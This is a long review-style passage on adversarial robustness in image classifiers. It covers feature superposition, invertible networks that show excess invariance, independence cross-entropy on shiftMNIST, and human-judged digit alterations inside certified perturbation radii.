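Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied how the arrangement of features determines the attack. They used a classification task in which the features are the classes. Each input contains one block of numbers per class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. This rule acts as the oracle, so they could check whether a perturbation had changed the true label instead of assuming it had not.

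Their network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_e$ to get a short vector $h$, then computes the score of each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. Consider an attack that should make class $k$ overtake class $j$:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$.
2. The lead of $k$ over $j$ therefore changes by $(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e\delta$.
3. This equals the inner product of $\delta$ with the fixed vector $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$.
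4. Among perturbations of a given L2 norm, the inner product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as that vector.

The best attack is therefore

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class enter $h$ along roughly the direction from which the network reads that class's score. The attack therefore changes the inputs of every class, including those that are neither the source nor the target, in proportion to how much the class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$.

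How much an attack between two classes affects a third depends on the directions of the classes. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has the direction (0, 1), and the attack goes from class 1 to class 2, along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with the attack is zero and the attack does not affect its inputs. If class 3 instead has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2 and the attack affects its inputs more than those of class 1 or class 2.

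Stevinson and colleagues compared these predictions with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored about 0. The agreement confirms the calculation but is weak evidence about the cause of the vulnerability, because the formula for the best attack holds for any linear network, with or without superposition.

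The controls are better evidence about the cause. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions settled at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the true label. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to the others during training, attacks between the remaining classes left its inputs untouched. They also varied the crowding and measured robust accuracy:

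| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row also adds classes, which could make the task harder for reasons unrelated to overlap. But the number of classes cannot explain the whole pattern, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

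### Why attacks transfer

If the overlaps between feature directions determine the attack, two networks with the same overlaps should fail under the same perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation, since a rotation leaves every overlap unchanged. They then vary how strongly the training data constrains the arrangement of the directions, using seven classes in two dimensions.

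With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network transferred to another. When pairs of classes tended to appear together, their directions were at right angles, which reduces the interference between them, and 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often appeared together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

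Ilyas and colleagues attributed the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to fragile patterns in the data that different networks all learn. In this task the data also cause transfer, but they do so by shaping how features are arranged inside the network.

### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the predictions on images by training vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class and correlated this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. They left out the source and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score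 for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises with crowding, as predicted. It also rose in two other architectures, and without a narrow layer when a strong penalty on large weights squeezed the representation into few dimensions. However, part of the effect is arithmetic, because with two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores. Any attack that raises the target's score must therefore move the others in a largely fixed pattern.

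The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer cut the average overlap by four fifths, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from a fifth to less than a sixth. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack rose only slightly. But the figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer has much more influence on which other classes an attack disturbs than on whether the attack succeeds. Earlier layers may also contain superposition, which widening the last layer would not remove.

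### Measuring superposition in larger networks

Checking the earlier layers is difficult because nobody knows all the features they store. Researchers estimate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret lower error as less superposition, because a layer with fewer features and less interference should be easier to reconstruct, and they had no other explanation for it. But the activations of robust networks may also vary along fewer independent directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct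 even if none of the features overlapped.

They also found that projected gradient descent raised the number of active dictionary features per image in the last stage from 126 to 351. This would follow if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once, but other unusual inputs might also activate more features in an autoencoder trained on ordinary images.

A different measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, computed each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

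$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while one feature with a 97% share and three with 1% shares together count as about 1.2. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower $F$ for a layer of fixed width. It lowered $F$ for hard tasks and narrow networks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but with two classes it raised $F$ to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

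These results contradict the simple prediction that robust networks always store fewer features. Interference could still play a role, because $F$ measures how many features are in use, not how their directions overlap. A wide layer might hold extra features in an arrangement that is harder to exploit. Both measures also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, so neither can be used to determine how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability.

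### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026) asks in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* whether the features that robust toy models lose are the non-robust ones. He used the toy model of Gorton and Lewis but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, so that the 70 weak features stood for non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training kept all 100.

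This connects the two explanations, because training against attacks discards fragile features and the remaining ones need less overlap. However, the construction makes the result unsurprising. When each feature is present in 20% of inputs, an attack of 10% of the average input norm has size about 1.3, while a weak feature's value never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore mask any weak feature completely, whether or not that feature overlaps with another.

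The toy model also has no labels, because its task is to reconstruct its input. Its weak features therefore cannot be useful for predicting a class, which the definition by Ilyas and colleagues requires. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation.

### A rival explanation or a mechanism

Adversarial vulnerability can arise without superposition. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that averages 100 weak clues is vulnerable even though it stores nothing along overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and their results on a controlled task support this. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the primary cause, but their evidence from ResNet18 is too indirect to establish this.

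Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the fact that a small change to the image can reverse its link to the label. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label the network assigns. Both can be true of one network, since a pattern may be faint in the image and also be represented along an overlapping direction.

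The relabelled-image experiments limit how far superposition can replace the older account. Networks trained on perturbed images learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that occur with the target class in real images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine features that are useful on their own. But if a perturbation towards "deer" only raised unrelated features that overlap with the deer direction by chance, a new network could not learn from it what deer look like. Accidental overlaps better fit Nakkiran's other perturbations, which fooled one network but from which new networks learned nothing.

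Superposition might also explain the instructive perturbations if the overlapping features are related in the data. Stevinson and colleagues found some sign of this in their vision transformers, where similar classes such as cats and dogs had directions closer together. But in their artificial task, the directions of classes that often appeared together moved to right angles. Superposition is therefore a plausible mechanism for many flaws peculiar to one network and perhaps for some non-robust features, but patterns in the data are still needed to explain why a network can learn from non-robust features.

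A decisive test would reduce the overlap between features in a full-scale network, keep its size and task the same, and measure its robustness. Nobody has done this. The nearest attempt is *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which fine-tuned language models so that their activations were sparse combinations of nearly orthogonal features, with no loss in task performance. It leaves open whether this makes the models harder to attack.

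## Changing what an image shows while the network's output stays fixed

Non-robust features and superposition help to explain why networks react to changes that people cannot see. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the opposite fault, in which a network ignores changes that people consider decisive. They asked which images get exactly the same class scores as a given photograph. These images are hard to find for an ordinary network because its layers discard information and cannot be run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues trained a classifier that discards no information.

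### Running a classifier backwards

An invertible network gives every input a different output, so anyone who has the output can compute the input exactly. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, describe a standard building block for such networks. It splits its list of numbers into two parts, $a$ and $b$, leaves $a$ alone and uses it to change $b$:

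$$(a,\ b) \;\mapsto\; \big(a,\ \ s(a)\,b + t(a)\big)$$

Subtracting $t(a)$ from the second part and then dividing by $s(a)$ undoes this step. Both functions are easy to recompute because $a$ has not changed. If $a = 2$, $b = 5$, $s(2) = 3$ and $t(2) = 1$, the output is (2, 16), and (16 − 1)/3 gives back 5. The functions $s$ and $t$ can be neural networks that discard information, as long as $s$ is never zero, because undoing the step requires computing $s$ and $t$, not inverting them. The next block keeps the second part fixed and changes $a$.

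An invertible network outputs as many numbers as it takes in. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 150,528 numbers. If 1,000 of the outputs serve as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the other 149,528 do not affect the ordinary training loss. Jacobsen and colleagues call these nuisance variables, but "leftovers" is a safer name because they can also contain information about the class.

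The attack needs no search:

1. Run an image $x_1$ through the network and keep its scores, $z_s(x_1)$.
2. Run an image $x_2$ from another class through the network and keep its leftovers, $z_n(x_2)$.
3. Join the two and run the network $F$ backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\ z_n(x_2)\big)$$

The composite $x^*$ looks like $x_2$ but has the same 1,000 scores as $x_1$, and therefore the same label and confidence. Jacobsen and colleagues show a row of images with plainly different contents that receive identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes. Most of what people would use to name the object was in the part of the representation outside the 1,000 scores.

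This attack would be uninteresting against a poor classifier, so they checked the network's accuracy. On ImageNet, its highest-scoring class was wrong for 29.5% of images. This top-1 error is close to that of ResNet-18, a small standard network.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested a case in which the true label is exactly defined. The inputs were points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and the label was the sphere a point was on, so only the distance from the centre mattered. Within the flat slice containing a data point and one of its composites, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained on the leftovers, did not fail in this way, so the leftovers held the missing information. They concluded that a lack of training data did not cause the failure.

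A reading note, *Adversarial Examples* (2019), objected that the analysis holds for fully invertible networks, which few people use. Jacobsen and colleagues had already partly answered this with ResNet-152, a large conventional network. Since it has no inverse, they used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of one image until the network's scores for it matched those for another. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of fault in ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers. They preserved only the confidence in the original class, a weaker condition than matching all the scores.

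These searches often end very close to the second image, so the result is also a sensitivity-based adversarial example. The searches therefore confirm that conventional networks give very different images the same output, but they don't show that excess invariance is a separate fault.

### What the composites prove

Any network that turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000 scores must have large pre-images. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when a single score is a smooth function of $d$ pixel values, the inputs that share a given score form a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, provided the gradient is not zero anywhere on that surface. By the same reasoning, fixing 1,000 scores typically leaves 149,528 dimensions in which the image can vary. Even a perfect classifier would have large pre-images, because it should ignore many differences between photographs of cats. A large pre-image is therefore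 not evidence of a fault, although it is a fault if the pre-image of a cat photograph contains a picture of a dog.

A composite's resemblance to $x_2$ is also unsurprising, since $x_2$ supplies more than 99% of its numbers. But if the scores captured every clue to the class, the remaining numbers from a dog photograph could not produce a picture of a dog by themselves. They could determine the lawn and the lighting, but the animal shown would have to match the scores.

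A better objection is that composites lie outside the data distribution. No real photograph combines the scores of a cat with the leftovers of a dog, and the training data included no such combinations. The composites show that the scores leave out much of what people use to recognise an object, but not how often this leads to errors on realistic photographs. Measuring that requires test images that look ordinary, like those in the digit experiments described below.

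### Why cross-entropy permits it

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Minimising it raises the information that the scores provide about the label $y$. Because the network is invertible, the scores and the leftovers together contain exactly as much information about the label as the image does. The chain rule of mutual information divides this total into two parts:

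$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

The second part is the information about the label that the leftovers add once the scores are known. Suppose each image has two features, a planted cue $c$ and the shape of the object $h$, and both equal the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the network uses $c$ as its score and leaves $h$ over, the score provides the full one bit of information about the label, and the leftover adds none. The cross-entropy can fall as low as it would if the network used both features, so the loss does not reward using $h$.

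However, the leftover alone also determines the label. We can reproduce the ImageNet attack in this small example by swapping leftovers between the two classes. The resulting image has $c = 1$ and $h = -1$, so its shape has changed but its score has not.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation of how training reaches this state. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that class. This factor falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once an easy feature has raised $p$ to 0.99 for an example, that example contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning other features as it did at $p = 0.5$.

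The chain rule does not determine which feature a network will prefer. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained networks on artificial images with two features per class, then tested them on images whose features indicated different classes. The networks preferred features that covered more pixels, varied less within a class and were present more consistently. When these factors were equal, it made no clear difference whether a feature was a colour, a shape or a texture.

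### Independence cross-entropy

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a loss that also penalises label information in the leftovers. They call it independence cross-entropy, and training with it works as follows:

1. The invertible network turns each image into scores and leftovers.
2. A second classifier, $D$, receives only the leftovers and learns to predict the label from them.
3. The network learns to give the correct class a high probability, as usual, and at the same time to make $D$ fail.
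4. Both keep training, so $D$ looks for whatever label information remains and the network tries to remove it.

With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $\varphi$ for those of $D$, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities computed from the scores, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\varphi \ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log D_\varphi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

In an ordinary network, step 3 would be pointless, because the network could make $D$ fail by deleting information. An invertible network cannot delete anything. To make the leftovers alone uninformative about the label, it has to rearrange the information, ideally by moving the neglected clues into the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term, which stabilises training and encourages the scores and leftovers to vary independently.

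This is adversarial representation learning, except that it tries to remove information about the label instead of the nuisance. It has the weakness that Sadeghi and colleagues demonstrated, which is that $D$ may fail to recover the information even though the leftovers still contain it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the loss protects a classifier against certain changes in the data. Write $I_D$ for information measured on the training distribution and $I_A$ for information measured after an adversary has changed the distribution. The theorem has three assumptions:

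- The leftovers contain no information about the label in training: $I_D(y;z_n) = 0$.
- The change does not add any: $I_A(y;z_n) \le I_D(y;z_n)$.
- The leftovers are no more informative in combination with the scores than alone: $I_A(y;z_n \mid z_s) \le I_A(y;z_n)$.

Together these force $I_A(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ to be zero. By the chain rule, the scores then contain all the information that the changed images hold about the label:

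$$I_A(y;z_s) = I_A(y;x)$$

(The published statement has the training distribution on the right-hand side, but this version is the one the proof supports.)

The second and third assumptions are about data the network has not seen. The cue and shape example shows how much depends on them. Each row of the table is an invertible way to divide the two features between score and leftover. The last column covers the case where the cue becomes random while the shape still equals the label.

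| Score | Leftover | Does the leftover predict the label in training? | Best accuracy with a random cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $h$ | Yes | 50% |
| $c + h$ | $c - h$ | No | 75% |
| $c$ | $c \times h$ | No | 50% |
| $h$ | $c \times h$ | No | 100% |

The new loss rules out the first row, as intended. In training, $c$ and $h$ are always equal, so $c - h$ is always 0 and $c \times h$ is always 1. The other three rows therefore all meet the requirement on the leftovers, and their scores all separate the classes, so nothing in the training data favors the fourth row over the second or third. But the third row still ignores the shape. Its leftover records only whether shape and cue agree, which means nothing until it is combined with the cue. The third assumption excludes this case. The second assumption excludes the second row, where $c - h$ begins to reveal the label once the cue is random.

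The first assumption did not hold in practice either. In the digit experiments, a classifier trained on the leftovers of a network with the new loss had an error of 27.7%, whereas guessing among ten digits would give 90%. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not apply to the networks that Jacobsen and colleagues trained, and the theorem is better treated as a reason to try the loss.

### Digits with a planted cue

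To test the loss, Jacobsen and colleagues created shiftMNIST, which adds a cue to the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one version, they switched on a single extra pixel whose position indicated the digit. In the other, each digit had its own background texture. In training, the cue always identified the digit, but for the test they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. The table gives the test errors for the same invertible architecture trained with each loss.

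| Planted cue | Error with cross-entropy | Error with independence cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Texture | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The digits without the extra pixel are ordinary MNIST images, so strange composites cannot explain these errors. The network can reach over 99% accuracy on such digits when it has to learn them, but here it largely failed to learn them because the extra pixel made that unnecessary.

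The larger gains that Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise come from a comparison with a different network, a conventional ResNet. Wolff and Wolff report that the standard classifier's accuracy in the pixel experiment fell from 100% to 13%, an error of 87%. That is about 52 percentage points higher than 34.7%, but about 30 of those points are the difference between the two architectures when both are trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the new loss accounts for the other 22.

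For the pixel cue, an error of 34.7% is still high. The test images contain no misleading pixel, so nothing in them should confuse a network that had learned the digits properly. The result for textures is harder to judge, because those test images contain two conflicting clues. Shen, Li and Liu (2019), in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, point out that nothing in the training data shows whether the label refers to the digit or to the texture. They expect a network that learns both equally to score about 50% on digits. The exact figure is 55% if the network follows the digit in half of the conflicting cases, because a random texture agrees with the digit 10% of the time. By that standard, the 40% accuracy of independence cross-entropy is a fair result.

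Shen and colleagues reached 54.5% on digits with a conventional convolutional network by training each layer to preserve information about the previous one. However, they chose the stage of training that worked best on digits in a validation set with random textures, which meant using images from the changed distribution. When they instead chose the stage that worked best on textures, accuracy on digits was 31.8%.

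Changing the data can have as much effect as changing the loss. Wolff and Wolff repeated the pixel experiment with ordinary cross-entropy, but kept only the training digits most typical of their class. The network learned the digits and ignored the pixel when the digits varied very little, but did the reverse when trained on the full variety of handwriting. In the original experiment, the network learned the pixel because it never varies, and features of real photographs are seldom that constant.

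### From digits to photographs

Jacobsen and colleagues tested independence cross-entropy only on MNIST and shiftMNIST, and the best-known later invertible classifiers for photographs used other losses. Fetaya and colleagues kept the division into scores and leftovers but trained the network to estimate how probable each image is given each class. Such a network has to model the whole image, so one might expect it to detect unusual images.

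When Fetaya and colleagues blended two MNIST digits of different classes, the network treated every intermediate image as real for only 0.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, it did so for all 1,179 pairs, and an attack designed to avoid detection succeeded every time. They attribute the difference to the amount of detail in photographs that is unrelated to the class. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most 3.3 of the thousands of bits needed to describe it, so getting the class right barely improves how well a network describes images. To test this explanation, they put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The network still classified 98% of them correctly but failed to detect blended images, as it had on CIFAR-10. Good results on plain digits, including those of independence cross-entropy, therefore don't reliably predict results on photographs.

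Invertible classifiers eventually reached good accuracy on photographs. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) introduced a loss that balances modelling the image against separating the classes, and its classifiers came close to standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied this loss to ImageNet. Their most accurate version classified 76.3% of images correctly, compared with 77.4% for a ResNet-50. Small-perturbation attacks needed changes about twice as large to fool the new network as to fool the ResNet-50, but the new network was no better at classifying images with noise, blur and similar damage.

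Neither test measures excess invariance, and the design allows it. Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre in the output space, and all the clouds have the same shape, so the label depends only on the directions that separate the 1,000 centres. There can be at most 999 of these. An attacker could replace the values in the other directions, of which there are at least 149,529, without changing any class probability.

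Other researchers changed the loss of conventional networks. *Gradient Starvation* proposes penalising large scores, so that the network cannot become extremely confident on the basis of one feature and the others still receive a training signal:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \text{scores} \rVert^2$$

The method was effective on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. A related method in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) controls how far the score for the correct class may exceed the others. On CelebA and two other datasets, it closed at least 61% of the gap between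 ordinary training and the best results from an easier setting where the validation data also recorded the misleading cue.

These methods do not require an invertible network, and they make a conventional network use a second, otherwise neglected clue. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network trained with the score penalty still learned the misleading colour, but it also learned the shapes, and its output usually followed the shapes rather than the colour. The CelebA result shows a gain for one neglected clue in real photographs, but removing every dog from the pre-image of a cat is a much broader aim. Testing that aim requires either human judgments of what a network's metamers show or attacks that change an image's true label within a fixed distance, like those Tramèr and colleagues used on digits.

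## Changing a digit's true label inside the range where a model is certified robust

Running a classifier backwards can produce images that differ from the original in every pixel. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same fault much closer to the original, inside the ε-ball where a robust model's label is supposed to be constant and correct. They found that people read many images inside the ball as a different digit, so a model that keeps its label throughout the ball misclassifies those images.

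Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) start from an extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work. A classifier that gives every input the same label withstands all sensitivity-based attacks, because no perturbation can change its prediction, but any change in the true label defeats it. A more realistic classifier rounds every pixel to black or white and passes the result to an ordinary network. MNIST digits are almost purely white on black, so rounding costs little accuracy, and it removes nearly any change smaller than 0.5 per pixel. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes at a brightness of 0.4, people can see the grey strokes, but rounding erases them, so the network receives the same input as before.

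A classifier that ignores part of its input can make both kinds of error. Jacobsen and colleagues also returned to the task with two concentric spheres, this time with a classifier that computes a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of its 500 coordinates. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can stretch the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the prediction. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and stretch the ignored ones, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. Each attack works from only one sphere, so a test that used just one attack would miss the errors on the other sphere.

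### Why no single radius works

The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Moving an upright stroke 20 pixels tall one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, because the stroke loses 20 on one side and gains 20 on the other. If moving the 3 one pixel to the right also changes 40 pixels, this harmless shift is twice as large in the L0 norm as the change of digit.

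Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an input $x$ with label $y$ a different true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the oracle and $\bot$ is the garbage class, so a change that only makes the image unreadable does not count. For the 3, $\varepsilon^*$ is at most 20. Anyone who trains a robust model has to choose a radius ε, and there is a problem on either side of $\varepsilon^*$:

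- If ε is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, the ball does not include the shifted 3, which is 40 pixels away. The model may still be too sensitive and mislabel it.
- If ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the ball includes the 5. A model that is robust throughout the ball must label this 5 as a 3.

The second error is certain, but the first may not occur, because a model may handle the shift correctly without robust training at that distance. The oracle is itself a classifier and makes neither error, so the trade-off comes from defining the required invariance by a distance. $\varepsilon^*$ also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius for a whole dataset can be too large for some images and too small for others.

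A distance that matched human judgement would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that such a distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because each can be turned into the other:

1. Given an aligned distance, store one correctly labelled example of each class. Any new input is closest to the stored example of its own class, so copying that example's label is always right.
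2. Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two inputs to 0 if they get the same label and to 1 if they do not. This distance is aligned.

Perfect alignment is a very strict requirement, because two 3s in very different handwriting must be closer to each other than a 3 is to an 8 that differs from it by one short stroke. The proof does not rule out an imperfectly aligned distance measure that still works much better than the usual norms.

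### Digits that people read differently

To test real models, Tramèr and colleagues needed digits whose true label had changed within a set distance. Their automatic method works as follows:

1. Take a test digit and a large set of training digits from other classes.
2. Rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and also slant and resize them. Keep the version closest to the test digit.
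3. For the L0 norm, sort the pixels that differ strongly into clusters, and copy different combinations of clusters into the test digit. A generative network trained on digits then selects the result that looks most like a real digit of its class. This selection halves the number of changed pixels on average.
4. For the L-infinity norm, move each pixel of the test digit towards the other digit by at most ε.

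The method does not use the model under test, so the same images can test any model. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. At ε = 0.4, new strokes could reach 40% brightness and existing strokes could fade to 60%.

Forty people then acted as the oracle, each labelling 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges gave the digit the same new label.

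| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic (26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The L0 figure of 55 is probably too high by the stated standard. Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 digits kept their old label and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107 digits out of 100. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues counted 48 digits that met the 70% threshold, which brings the total to 100. For the other seven, a new label may have been the most common answer but fallen short of 70%.

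### How the models labelled them

The next table covers only the automatic alterations that succeeded. For each model, it shows how often the model gave the new label, alongside its ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. ABS fits a separate model to each digit class and chooses the class whose model best explains the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white. The sparse model is a defence designed for the L0 norm.

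| Model | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | New label, L-infinity 0.3 | New label, L-infinity 0.4 | Robust accuracy, L0 | New label, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 92% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 56% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 40% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 47% |
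| Sparse | 8% | 19% | 27% | 45% | 38% |

All the defended models agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. The two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 gave the new label to none of the digits whose true label had changed within that distance.

These percentages come from few images. At ε = 0.3, only 21 automatic alterations succeeded, so 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended model. In the 2019 version, the undefended model gave the new label to only 54% of the L0 examples. This was slightly less than ABS and the network with L-infinity training, both of which scored the same as in the table.

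Tramèr and colleagues obtained better evidence by keeping the architecture fixed and varying only the radius used in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with a larger radius gave the new labels less often. The excess invariance also extended beyond the training radius, although the robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to perturbations of that size that changed the true label.

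One certified network has a valid proof that it labels 87% of test digits correctly under any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4, where "correctly" means with the original label. At this radius, it kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63% of the 100 (the paper's introduction says 60%). Most of that agreement came from digits whose true label the alteration had failed to change. The true label did change for 37 digits, and the network can have labeled at most four of those correctly, because it gave a new label to only four digits in total. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about what it would score by always repeating the original label.

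### Overly robust features

Networks that give a 3 and a nearby 5 the same label do well on the ordinary test set, even though they should lose accuracy somewhere. Part of the reason is that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large version of the dataset might contain none of the altered digits. But the networks must also have found features that predict the labels even under very large perturbations, which Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, and perturbations of 0.4 hardly affect it, although it is not what makes a digit an 8.

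They adapt the model of Tsipras and colleagues to show how training comes to favor such features. The true label is the sign of a first number, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second number is either 1 or −1. Suppose its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time in the world but 95% in the dataset, because whoever prepared the dataset removed unusual examples. The table omits the model's many weak clues and its small share of wrong labels.

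| Classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary data | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle under attack, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Second number | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

With ε = 0.4, adversarial training correctly leads the classifier to rely on the first number. With ε = 0.99, an attacker can change the sign of the first number and with it the true label, but training still counts the old label as correct. The perfect classifier then scores zero, so training leads the classifier to rely on the second number instead. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe cause the opposite error, because they predict the label but change too easily.

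If we know that the second number should not matter, we can remedy this by randomising it in the training data, so that the network can learn only from the first. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training images before adding the adversarial perturbation. The resulting networks gave the new labels more often. High robust accuracy at large radii also became harder to reach, which is a good sign because reaching it would require the network to be wrong by human standards.

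Still, the networks trained this way against large perturbations did worse than an undefended one on the altered digits. Augmentation can only stop a network from using features that vary under the chosen transformations. For instance, moving a digit by a few pixels barely changes its number of bright pixels, so a network could still use that number.

### Digits and photographs

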